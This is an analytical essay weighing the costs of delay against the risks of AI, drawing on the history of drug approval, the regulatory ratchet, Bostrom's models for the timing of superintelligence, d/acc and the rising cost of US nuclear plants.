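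Delay can cause permanent losses. When the World Health Organization stepped up its smallpox vaccination campaign in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year, and ten years later it was gone. If the same campaign had started a year later, about two million more people would have died. Delay can also make people permanently poorer. In an economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, if every improvement arrives a year late, people are about 2 per cent poorer in every later year than they would have been.

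Many people feel that letting someone die of a disease is less bad than approving a product that kills. In a Twitter audio discussion with Andreessen and the founders of e/acc, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a participant called Amjad objected that people allow bad things to happen through inaction and "for some reason that's 'morally better'". He has a point about governments, because a regulator who forbids a treatment is doing something to the patients who want it. The distinction still has some force when a technology endangers bystanders, such as the neighbours of a badly run chemical plant, because they have not agreed to the risk as a patient can with a new drug.

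### Why regulators err towards strictness

A drug regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying one that works. If she approves a harmful drug, its victims can be identified, and politicians hold hearings about them. If she delays a drug that works, people die of the disease they already had, and usually nobody can say which of them the drug would have saved. A regulator who cares about her career will therefore worry more about approving a harmful drug, even when delays kill more people.

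The classic test of the argument comes from the thalidomide disaster. Around 1960, doctors in dozens of countries gave the drug to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. American law already required evidence that new drugs were safe, and Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), used that requirement to keep thalidomide off the market. She became a national hero. In 1962 Congress responded to the disaster with a law that also required manufacturers to prove that new drugs worked.

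The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the new law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He used data from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number was less than half his prediction. He found few signs that the missing drugs were mostly useless ones. He estimated that patients lost far more from going without good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones.

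Peltzman probably attributed too much of the decline in new drugs to the law. Drug introductions had started to fall before Congress acted, and they fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas accounted for this in 1978 by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. Something other than the American law was clearly making new drugs harder to discover, but the law very likely made the decline worse.

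In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared Britain and the United States and found that many useful medicines reached British patients years earlier, a delay that became known as the drug lag. Beta-blockers were a prominent example. They prevent deaths after heart attacks, and many people die when a drug like that is delayed. But British doctors also prescribed the beta-blocker practolol, which damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American patients were lucky to have avoided it.

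A later reform provided a better test. Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Both findings can be right if reviewers made some mistakes when they hurried but patients as a whole still gained from the extra speed.

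This is good evidence that a regulator can be too slow, but it also shows that the bias can change when the people who would benefit know who they are and organise, which makes the missing benefits visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters and demanded faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its procedures. Of the new drugs that both American and European regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, almost two thirds reached American patients first.

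The AI industry is well placed to do that. A patient whose cancer an AI system might cure in 2035 doesn't yet know they would benefit, but the companies that would profit from the system can already hire lobbyists. Regulators may even be biased towards too little caution about extinction. They fear blame for the kinds of harm that people have seen before, which human extinction is not, and nobody would be left to blame them if it happened.

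Drug approval also shows that the right amount of caution depends on what people stand to lose. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated in 2019 that the usual statistical standard for approving a drug is much too strict for pancreatic cancer, because dying patients lose little by trying something that fails. Most people alive today have more to lose than those patients if AI goes wrong, although some do not.

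### Rules that tighten and seldom loosen

The regulatory ratchet is the tendency of rules to tighten after accidents or new findings and rarely loosen again. People demand a new rule after an accident, but they rarely call for its repeal after years of safe operation, since they may credit the rule for the good record. Companies that have paid to comply may also defend the rule because it keeps out new competitors. The US Code of Federal Regulations grew from about 23,000 pages in 1960 to more than 180,000 by 2020. Advocates of nuclear power blame both the ratchet and regulators' fear of visible accidents for the industry's decline.

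Page counts are a crude measure of regulation, since a one-line ban can be more severe than a long rule. The ratchet is also common but not inevitable, since governments do sometimes loosen rules. In 1978 Congress stopped a federal board from setting air fares and routes, and a few years later it abolished the board, while leaving the safety rules for aircraft in place.

In AI, the fear is that a temporary pause would become permanent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) lists this among many ways a pause could go wrong, but the first danger on its list is that governments pause too early. If nothing bad happens, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. Legislators could guard against a permanent pause by writing laws that expire unless renewed. That would be sensible for any law about a technology that changes this fast, and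 it's a much smaller step than having no law.

### Is the risk small, or out of regulators' reach?

Someone can dismiss the risk from AI by saying that it's tiny or that regulation wouldn't reduce it. Prakash Narayanan, an online commentator who once had "e/acc" in his profile, made the first argument in a debate with Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argued that AI has many players and that, because somebody has to pay for every data centre, the market will prevent any one system from taking control of the future.

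Competition and cost may well make a sudden takeover less likely, but a probability of zero is indefensible, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who holds it. Narayanan also gave a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050, which many people would regard as doom.

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, defended a more moderate view in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He expects AI systems to cause serious harm, but he thinks the failures will fall short of extinction and give people a chance to learn and stop dangerous projects. This is how most technologies became safe. Learning from failures works if the early ones are small enough to survive and alarming enough that somebody acts on them. Shapira doubted that anyone at the AI companies was ready to press a stop button. Korman's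 argument also depends on governments being willing to step in, so it hardly supports opposing regulation in general.

The second route is to accept the danger but deny that rules would help. Bostrom suggests several ways rules could fail. Developers could move to less scrupulous countries. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where there is less oversight. Badly written rules could produce "safety theater", with companies filling in forms instead of making their systems safer. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so progress afterwards would be sudden and harder to control.

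These dangers are real, and some proposed rules would probably suffer from them, but they don't show that every rule would. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a forum summary of the philosopher's views, Ord believes that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). He argues that if progress is gradual, both governments will be able to see the danger in the systems they already have, whereas sceptics assume it will remain abstract. Nobody knows whether he's right. A person who is unsure should give regulation some chance of working, and the question is then how large that chance has to be to justify regulating.

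### A break-even rule

A simple comparison makes the disagreement easier to locate. Suppose that a government can delay advanced AI by T years. The delay saves more lives than it costs only if

Δp × L > B × T

Here Δp is the amount by which the delay cuts the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone, L is the number of lives at stake, and B is the number of lives AI would have saved in each year of the delay. The left side is the expected number of lives the delay saves, and the right side is the number lost to it.

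If AI would save a million lives a year, fewer than are lost on the roads, a five-year delay would result in five million preventable deaths. Dividing by a world population of eight billion gives a break-even Δp of 0.0625 percentage points, or about one chance in 1,600. If AI would save 60 million lives a year, the same delay would result in 300 million preventable deaths, and the break-even Δp would rise to 3.75 percentage points.

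The larger figure, 60 million lives saved a year, is close to an upper limit. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. AI would therefore have to prevent nearly every death in the world from the moment it arrived.

Someone who thinks AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone should therefore oppose a five-year delay if B is 60 million, even if the delay would remove the whole risk. If B is one million, the same person should support a delay that lowers the risk from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. Two people can agree about the danger and disagree about regulation because one expects AI to cure ageing within a year and the other expects better cancer scans. The public argument is mostly about the probability of doom, but B can matter just as much.

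B is probably well below its limit in the first years. Even Bostrom, who has very high hopes for superintelligence, doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Vitalik Buterin wrote in a post on 8 November 2026 that many things besides AI hold science back, so slowing AI by one year would slow scientific research "by much less than one year" (reported by Frances, 2026, in *Crypto Bubble Check*). If a five-year delay to AI set medicine back by only one year, the break-even point would fall from 3.75 percentage points to 0.75, even with B at 60 million.

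Buterin was defending a slower build-up of data centres, which he thought would sacrifice little. He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what larger ones could have done in two. Meanwhile, people could prepare for AI-assisted hacking and engineered diseases. He said this case did not depend on controversial "doomer arguments", and he's right that it holds even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. But the faster algorithms improve, the less extra time a limit on data centres gives people to prepare.

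The rule also counts every death equally, which can mislead in either direction. Most people who die in a given year are old. They lose less than the average person would in an extinction if AI would have given them another ten years each, but as much as anyone if it would have made them young again. The rule also leaves out wealth. Including it would strengthen the case for speed, since extra income makes people's lives better as well as longer.

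The most important complication is that Δp could be negative, because a delay that pushed development into secret military programmes could increase the risk. No value of B would then justify the delay. An accelerationist who wants to win the argument should therefore concentrate on showing that a particular delay wouldn't make people safer, which general complaints about regulators don't establish.

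### Counting future generations

Suppose we also count the people who would never be born if everyone died. About 130 million children are born each year, and at that rate roughly a trillion more people would be born over 8,000 years. Setting L at a trillion changes the break-even point for a five-year delay as follows.

| Lives at stake (L) | AI saves 1 million a year | AI saves 60 million a year |
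|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.0625 percentage points | 3.75 percentage points |
| 1 trillion | 0.0005 percentage points | 0.03 percentage points |

If we count the people who could live over the next 8,000 years, a five-year delay is worth it even if AI would end nearly all death, as long as the delay reduces the risk of extinction by three chances in 10,000. 8,000 years is a modest guess about how long humanity could last.

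Bostrom took this much further in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), which begins with a case for speed. Stars are burning without anyone using their energy, and by his conservative estimate, every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses 100 trillion potential human lives. But those galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would waste less than one per cent of what they could support. He concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

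The best argument for haste rests on the interests of people who are alive now and will soon die. This is awkward for the founders of e/acc, whose physics-based case hardly considers those interests. The founders want intelligence to spread to the stars, and by that standard a few years' delay is a negligible loss compared with extinction, which would forfeit everything.

Counting the future doesn't justify waiting forever, because humanity also faces dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs these background dangers against the one-time risk of launching AGI. Suppose that other causes have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, and that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. Once the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, another year of research reduces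 it by 0.1 percentage points, which only matches the danger of waiting. After that, it's better to launch. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble. Still, if the AI risk starts at 20 per cent, reducing it to 1 per cent at that pace takes about 28 years, far longer than e/acc would accept.

Some philosophers object to counting the extra lives. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it's bad for somebody who exists, and people who are never born miss nothing. Others accept that future people matter but distrust any calculation in which a tiny change in probability outweighs hundreds of millions of actual deaths. On either view, the argument is again about the eight billion people alive today, and accelerationists have a better chance of winning it.

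### The operation and the patient

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most thorough attempt to work out when developing superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette and compares developing it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will die of the disease.

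His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and kept everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. With a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The limit is that high almost entirely because of the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the same formula would give a limit of 33 per cent.

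Averages like this are a poor guide to what people want. At a risk of 97 per cent, everyone would very probably die at once, but the 3 per cent chance of an enormously long life offsets that loss in the average. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and in later versions of the model extra years gradually lose value. People also choose heart surgery for themselves, whereas a few companies would be making this choice for everyone.

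The later models are about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. If p is the current risk, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it, the simplest version implies that waiting a little longer is worthwhile only while the risk is falling each year by more than

m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. With a risk of 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points. This threshold helps explain why he finds that it's usually best to launch immediately when the risk is low, since there is little left to cut. An early launch is also better when safety research is very slow, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The exception is when the risk is so extreme that it's better never to launch.

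Bostrom's simplest calculation overstates the harm of short delays because it assumes that 1/40 of people die each year. In a population of eight billion, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, over three times the number he reports. He chose the rate because it gives the right average lifespan, but most people who die are old, and far fewer people die in the next few years than his model implies. With the actual death rate, the 1.9 points fall to about 0.55. The case for some delay is therefore stronger than the calculation suggests, even for people who care only about those alive today.

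His more detailed models already include a delay. Researchers can learn much more about safety once they have the system to study, so he expects rapid progress then, followed by diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. The tests only help if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, which competition discourages.

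The best timing also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy child has time to wait. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, it should generally launch sooner. This is a serious moral argument for speed, and e/acc's writers should use it. Many grandparents, though, would presumably prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake.

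Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One reader of the LessWrong version predicted that people would quote the paper as vague support for acceleration and forget how much it assumes away. The worry is reasonable, since 97 per cent is easier to remember than its conditions. Bostrom added his own warning to a forum copy, writing that he had planned to analyse existential risk and future generations as well, and that anyone who wants to know the best timing overall must take other important factors into account.

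### Growth, risk and learning

Economists have asked how much danger faster growth is worth. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it before switching it off. The best choice depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer.

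In Jones's model, society should run the AI for 40 years if every doubling of income improves life by the same amount. Income then rises about 55-fold, with about a one in three chance that everyone dies. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4 per cent, because richer people gain less from another dollar and have more to lose if they die. But when Jones lets AI reduce ordinary mortality as well, the acceptable risk rises sharply, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does.

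The strongest economic case for accelerating AI is therefore medical. Longer lives justify much more danger than cheaper goods and faster growth do, at least in rich countries. So a government could keep much of the benefit by speeding up medical uses of AI while being more careful with general-purpose systems, provided the medical advances don't depend on those systems.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied a different problem in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They assume that a new technology raises productivity growth in many sectors but might be very harmful, and that society gradually learns how dangerous it is. In their model, it's usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster as people grow more confident that it's safe. Companies left to themselves adopt it too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause.

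They also found that if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, it can be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly, even though greater benefits seem like a reason to hurry. An accelerationist can reply that people learn about a technology mainly by using it, so slow adoption also means slow learning. That is often true of chatbots, whose faults came to light when millions of people tried them. But learning by use is much less helpful when people could discover a danger only by suffering it.

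### d/acc, or choosing among technologies

In all of these models, society can only speed up or slow down AI. Buterin (2023) rejected that choice in *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He agreed that technology would make the future far brighter than the present, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. Some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, and some reduce the harm that others do. He didn't expect the pursuit of profit to produce the right mix without deliberate human choices.

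His alternative, d/acc, favours technologies that protect people. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. In a follow-up essay, Buterin (2025) gave as examples open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add corrections to misleading posts. He wants protection that doesn't depend on a powerful protector, and contrasts democratic Switzerland with the lords and castles of feudalism.

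D/acc is the most useful revision of the claim that technology does more good than harm. The claim may be true on average, but people can choose to develop technologies that are better than average. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would protect people from both ordinary flu and an engineered virus, and it's hard to see how an attacker could use it. Governments can also pay for air filters without forbidding anything, so much of d/acc should appeal even to people who distrust regulators.

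Verdon has accepted the underlying principle at least once. In an earlier debate with the AI safety advocate Connor Leahy, he eventually agreed that some technologies might deserve a ban, according to a listener's notes in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*. That leaves the dispute over which technologies to ban and who decides.

Those questions are hard to answer about AI because the same system can often serve both attackers and defenders. If AGI arrives before the defences are ready, helping the defenders may not be enough, and someone will have to consider slowing other AI development.

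Buterin's concern about power makes the timing even more important. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that if every AI system grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, whoever is slightly ahead pulls further away. That makes Verdon's hope that widely shared AI will keep any one group from dominating less plausible.

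Buterin and Verdon discussed these questions on a16z crypto's podcast, in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (March 2026). The podcast belongs to Andreessen's investment firm, which has a financial interest in fast AI development, though this has no bearing on who was right. The programme notes summarise Verdon's position as "go faster, progress is the only path forward" and Buterin's as the view that we must accelerate carefully "or risk losing control".

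According to Coinlive's account of the debate, Buterin said that he wasn't opposed to AGI but thought it would be safer if it arrived in eight years than in four. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile but a 400-year delay unacceptable. He added that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that take account of people's individual circumstances. As an example of "extremely imbalanced acceleration", he pointed to American cities where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless.

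Under the break-even rule, his two judgements depend on how many lives AI would save each year and how much a delay would reduce the risk. With eight billion lives at stake and AI saving 60 million a year, a four-year delay has to reduce the risk by three percentage points to be worthwhile. A 400-year delay would cost 24 billion lives, more than the number at stake, so no reduction in risk could justify it. If AI would save only a million lives a year, a four-year delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.05 percentage points, and a 400-year delay by five. Someone who rejects the very long delay while ignoring future generations must therefore expect AI to save many lives each year, or doubt that centuries of extra work would make it much safer.

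Buterin also questioned whether humanity can choose the eight-year path. Verdon goes further and regards progress as inevitable. Both men fear concentrated power over AI. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reported that by December 2026 Buterin was applying this worry to the safety movement. He criticised a plan for safety-minded laboratories to race ahead in secret and then push for a worldwide halt, and argued instead for stronger defences and wider access to AI. He would welcome more time before AGI, but not if it meant letting a few laboratories decide what happens when it arrives.

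## The case that regulation stopped American nuclear power

Andreessen claims that the United States "effectively outlawed" nuclear power. The serious version of this claim is that rules made reactors so slow and expensive to build that utilities stopped ordering them. It isn't literally true that reactors were outlawed, since regulators never banned them and utilities finished about 50 after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. E/acc's writers don't argue the serious version in detail. The fullest accounts are *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), by the physicist Bernard Cohen, and *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), by the engineer Jack Devanney.

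### How a reactor got its licence

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 and let private companies into the nuclear business in 1954, as Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) recount in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The AEC had to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Many people doubted that one agency could do both honestly, and in 1974 Congress split it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975.

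Under both agencies, a utility needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. It applied for the permit with a preliminary design and a safety analysis. The agency's staff reviewed them, an independent panel of experts gave its opinion, and a licensing board held a public hearing. The utility could then start building while its engineers were still working out the details. Years later, with the plant nearly complete, it applied for the operating licence and went through another review. Opponents could request another hearing then, and could challenge either decision in federal court.

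Granting the operating licence only after construction suited a young industry whose designs changed quickly, but it meant that a company could spend billions on a plant without knowing whether it could ever run it. *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants*, a chapter in Cohen (1990), gives the example of Shoreham on Long Island. The NRC required evacuation exercises before it would license the finished plant, and officials in Suffolk County refused to take part. After years of delay the NRC issued the licence anyway, but by then New York State had offered to buy the plant for one dollar and dismantle it. Local politicians had stopped a plant that the federal regulator wanted to see running, and the regulator's own rule on evacuation exercises had given them the means to do so.

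The courts lengthened the process too. In 1969 Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC wasn't taking this duty seriously enough. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, an article from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power, reports that licensing all but stopped for two years while the agency rewrote its procedures. The article also reports that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build than earlier ones and cost about 25 per cent more.

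According to Cohen's figures, which come from the engineering firm United Engineers, the time a utility needed to take a nuclear project from its start to operating tests grew from under five years in 1967 to more than ten in 1980. The stage before breaking ground went from 16 months to 54, and the stage from breaking ground to operating tests went from 42 months to 70.

Regulators could also order changes to a plant already under construction. These changes, called backfits, cost far more than the same features in a new design because workers may have to tear out finished pipes or chip away concrete. In a review of Devanney's book, Jason Crawford (2021), who writes about the history of technology, quotes its account of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. A 1974 study by Congress's auditors listed 23 changes there that required builders to add a component or rip one out and rebuild it. The owners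 had planned to finish in 1973 for $300 million, but the plant started running in 1981 and cost $1.7 billion. Consumer prices roughly doubled over those eight years, so the cost nearly tripled even after adjusting for inflation.

### No safe dose, and no fixed limit on cost

Devanney traces the rules to a theory about radiation. Under the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, and no dose is so low that it carries no risk:

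extra risk of fatal cancer ≈ 5% × dose in sieverts

The sievert measures radiation dose by its likely effect on the body. Under the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, a commonly used estimate is that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. Americans receive about 3 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the additional dose from a plant to 1 millisievert a year for a member of the public and 50 for a worker. If a million people each received one extra millisievert, LNT would predict 50 additional deaths from cancer.

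If every dose does some harm, staying under the limit isn't enough, so regulators also require plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Devanney's main argument is that regulators treat a safety measure as "reasonable" as long as nuclear power with the measure still costs about as much as other kinds of power. As Crawford puts it, if nuclear power becomes cheap, "the regulators have not done their job". Suppose coal power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and an engineer finds a way to produce nuclear power for 4. Regulators can then require the plant to spend the extra cent on reducing doses further, and since no dose is considered safe, there is always something to spend it on. By this argument, nuclear power can never become cheaper than its competitors.

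Devanney uses this to explain the timing of the cost increases. When oil prices tripled between 1969 and 1973, demand for both coal and nuclear plants boomed, and the costs of both rose. Coal companies paid higher wages and dug in worse mines. Nuclear companies, anxious to get their plants approved, stopped resisting new safety requirements. When fuel prices later fell, coal's costs came down, but the nuclear rules stayed in place, the pattern called the regulatory ratchet. Devanney also thinks the NRC has little reason to loosen them, because the agency takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for electricity. He argues that with fast construction and cheap loans, a modern reactor could produce power at 3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

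The point about blame is persuasive, and it matches how drug regulators behave. Crawford adds that the NRC charges applicants nearly $300 an hour for its reviews and so earns more when it delays. The fees explain less, because Congress did not require the agency to recover almost its whole budget from the industry until 1990, after most of the cost increases.

A bigger problem with the story about ALARA is that the NRC did put a number on "reasonable", and that number didn't depend on the price of coal. In 1975 the commission decided that a utility had to add equipment to reduce a reactor's routine emissions if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem avoided. A person-rem is a hundredth of a sievert to one person. With the 5 per cent estimate, that comes to $2 million for each cancer death prevented. This was generous for the time, but after inflation it's close to the value American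 agencies now place on saving a life.

LNT on its own doesn't justify unlimited spending either, because it assigns tiny doses only tiny risks. If a hundredth of a millisievert gives someone a one in two million chance of fatal cancer, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, then preventing that dose is worth $5.

Devanney's account also predicts the wrong outcome. A regulator who limited the industry's spending to what it could afford would have kept nuclear power slightly more expensive than coal, and utilities would have gone on building some reactors. Instead they cancelled dozens. The ratchet may account for part of this, if regulators tightened the rules while fuel was expensive and left them in place when it became cheap. But then the ratchet is the main explanation, and it would operate whichever theory of radiation regulators used.

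Finally, ALARA concerns the doses that people receive in normal operation, whereas the costly requirements in Devanney's book are mostly about accidents. One rule required designers to assume that a main cooling pipe could instantly break in two, so they had to add heavy restraints to stop broken pipes from whipping around, as well as larger emergency cooling systems. He says steel doesn't fail that way and that engineers should rely on a pipe leaking before it breaks. He does connect such rules to LNT, arguing that people who think every dose is dangerous will regard any leak as a disaster. That is a plausible explanation of public fear, but the connection is much looser than the one through ALARA.

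### Steel, labour and time

Cohen's argument depends more on construction records than on radiation theory. Large plants completed in the early 1970s typically cost $170 million. Plants of the same size completed in 1983 cost $1.7 billion on average, although consumer prices had only risen 2.2-fold. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, paid $146 per kilowatt of capacity for its Dresden plants in 1970–71 and $1,880 for the plants it completed in 1985–87. Cohen asks how companies that had built reactors quickly and cheaply could have become incompetent within a decade.

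Cohen argues that the builders were building something different under different conditions. Between the early and late 1970s, new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 per cent, the concrete by 27 per cent, the piping by 50 per cent and the electrical cable by 36 per cent. Cohen cites a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory for these increases. Other estimates are higher. Crawford quotes Devanney's figures for a plant that needed 670,000 yards of cable in 1973 and almost twice as much by 1978. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2020) says that the quantities of steel, concrete and cable all roughly doubled over the same five years. He also says that the number of NRC guides and positions rose from 4 in 1970 to 304 in 1978.

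Between 1976 and 1988, labour costs at a typical nuclear project rose by 18.7 per cent a year, compared with 7.7 per cent for materials and 5.7 per cent for prices in general. About half the labour bill was for engineers, supervisors and other professionals. Cohen blames what he calls regulatory turbulence, the disruption that follows when rules change during construction. If two pipes got in each other's way, a supervisor would once have moved one a few inches. Later he had to ask the head office, where engineers re-ran their calculations for vibration and earthquakes while the pipefitters stood idle.

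Cohen's own data suggest that the rules alone can't have made reactors unaffordable, because some companies coped with them at a moderate cost. United Engineers kept separate estimates for the typical plant and for a small group with the lowest costs. In 1987 labour came to $1,520 per kilowatt at the typical plant and $660 at the lowest-cost ones, although both bought the same materials at the same prices and had to satisfy the same NRC. From 1976 to 1988 the cost of a typical nuclear plant rose about 2.4-fold after inflation, while that of the lowest-cost group rose by around 35 per cent, not much more than the 25 per cent for coal plants. Cohen attributes the gap to luck with designs and to managers who kept in close touch with the NRC and anticipated new rules. He is probably right that regulatory turbulence made good management much more important.

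Cohen also claims that, apart from the Three Mile Island changes, no technical discovery in those years justified more spending on safety. This leaves out the fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975, which Crawford's review mentions for a different purpose. A worker checking a seal with a candle set fire to the foam around some cables, and the plant was out of action for about a year. Cables for several safety systems ran close together, so the fire damaged systems that were meant to back each other up. The NRC responded with rules on keeping cables apart and protecting them from fire. Some of the extra spending therefore protected against a danger that had already appeared.

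Regulators also loosened some rules, so it is not quite true that they "only tightened" them. In the 1980s the NRC limited its own power to order backfits. For any backfit beyond what it considered adequate protection, it had to show a substantial gain in safety that justified the cost. In 1987 it allowed utilities to leave out many pipe restraints if they could show that a pipe would leak before it broke, which is the approach Devanney recommends. These changes came too late to help most of the plants, which were already complete or cancelled.

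### How a delay becomes a bill

A reactor earns nothing until it runs, but its owner pays interest on every dollar from the day it is spent. If the owner spends an amount Cₜ at time t and the plant opens at time T, then at an interest rate r its full cost is

total cost = sum of Cₜ × (1 + r)^(T − t)

A plant's overnight cost is what it would cost in labour and materials if workers could build it at once. Suppose that cost is $1 billion, and the utility spends $200 million at the start of each of five years and pays 10 per cent interest. When the plant opens at the end of the fifth year, the first payment has grown to $322 million and the last to $220 million, bringing the total cost to $1.34 billion.

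Suppose that hearings and redesigns stretch the same work over ten years, at $100 million a year. With interest, the first payment grows to $259 million and the total comes to $1.75 billion, so the same plant costs the utility $410 million more. If the finished plant stands idle for three years while its owner waits for a licence, interest on the whole sum adds another $580 million.

| What happens to the $1 billion plant | Total at 5% interest | Total at 10% interest |
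|---|---|---|
| Built in five years | $1.16 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Built in ten years | $1.32 billion | $1.75 billion |
| Built in ten years, then idle for three | $1.53 billion | $2.33 billion |

Delay is most expensive at the end, when the owner has already spent nearly all the construction money. Cohen reports that opponents of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire held up construction for two years over the effect of warm water on sea life. Then the governor of Massachusetts refused to cooperate in emergency planning, which delayed the completed plant by about three more years and cost a billion dollars, or over $900,000 a day. The table also omits the cost of buying electricity elsewhere during a delay and of any redesign the delay causes.

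Cohen overestimates the effect of delay, which depends heavily on interest rates. He says that project times rose from 7 years in 1971 to 12 in 1980, and that this roughly doubled the final cost of a plant. The real cost of labour and materials also doubled, so he concludes that the regulatory ratchet quadrupled the cost "quite aside from the effects of inflation". But his multiplier for 1980 is based on inflation of 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the early 1970s. If the multiplier grows steadily with time, five extra years would have added about a quarter to the cost at 1973 rates and about 60 per cent at 1980 rates. That reduces his fourfold increase to between 2.5 and 3.2 times, and even this range assumes that regulators caused all of the delay and all of the rise in labour and materials costs.

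An industry that competes with coal to sell electricity would still struggle to survive a tripling of its largest cost.

### Costs before and after Three Mile Island

The most widely used cost data come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which gives overnight costs, in 2010 dollars, for 349 reactors in seven countries. In the United States, costs fell during the 1950s and 1960s as companies moved from small demonstration reactors to commercial ones, then rose. Of the 48 American reactors started between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident at Three Mile Island, the earliest cost $600 to $900 per kilowatt and the latest about $1,800 to $2,500, an increase that the Cato Institute puts at 190 per cent.

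Costs had nearly tripled before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The AEC had also tightened its rules during these years, so the timing fits the case against regulation, but not the popular story that one accident and the panic after it ruined a healthy industry. Utilities had also lost interest by then. Koomey points out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* that they placed their last order in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

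The accident began with small equipment failures at a plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. The operators had misleading information in the control room and weren't trained to work out what was wrong, so they cut back the emergency cooling that would have saved the reactor. Part of the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

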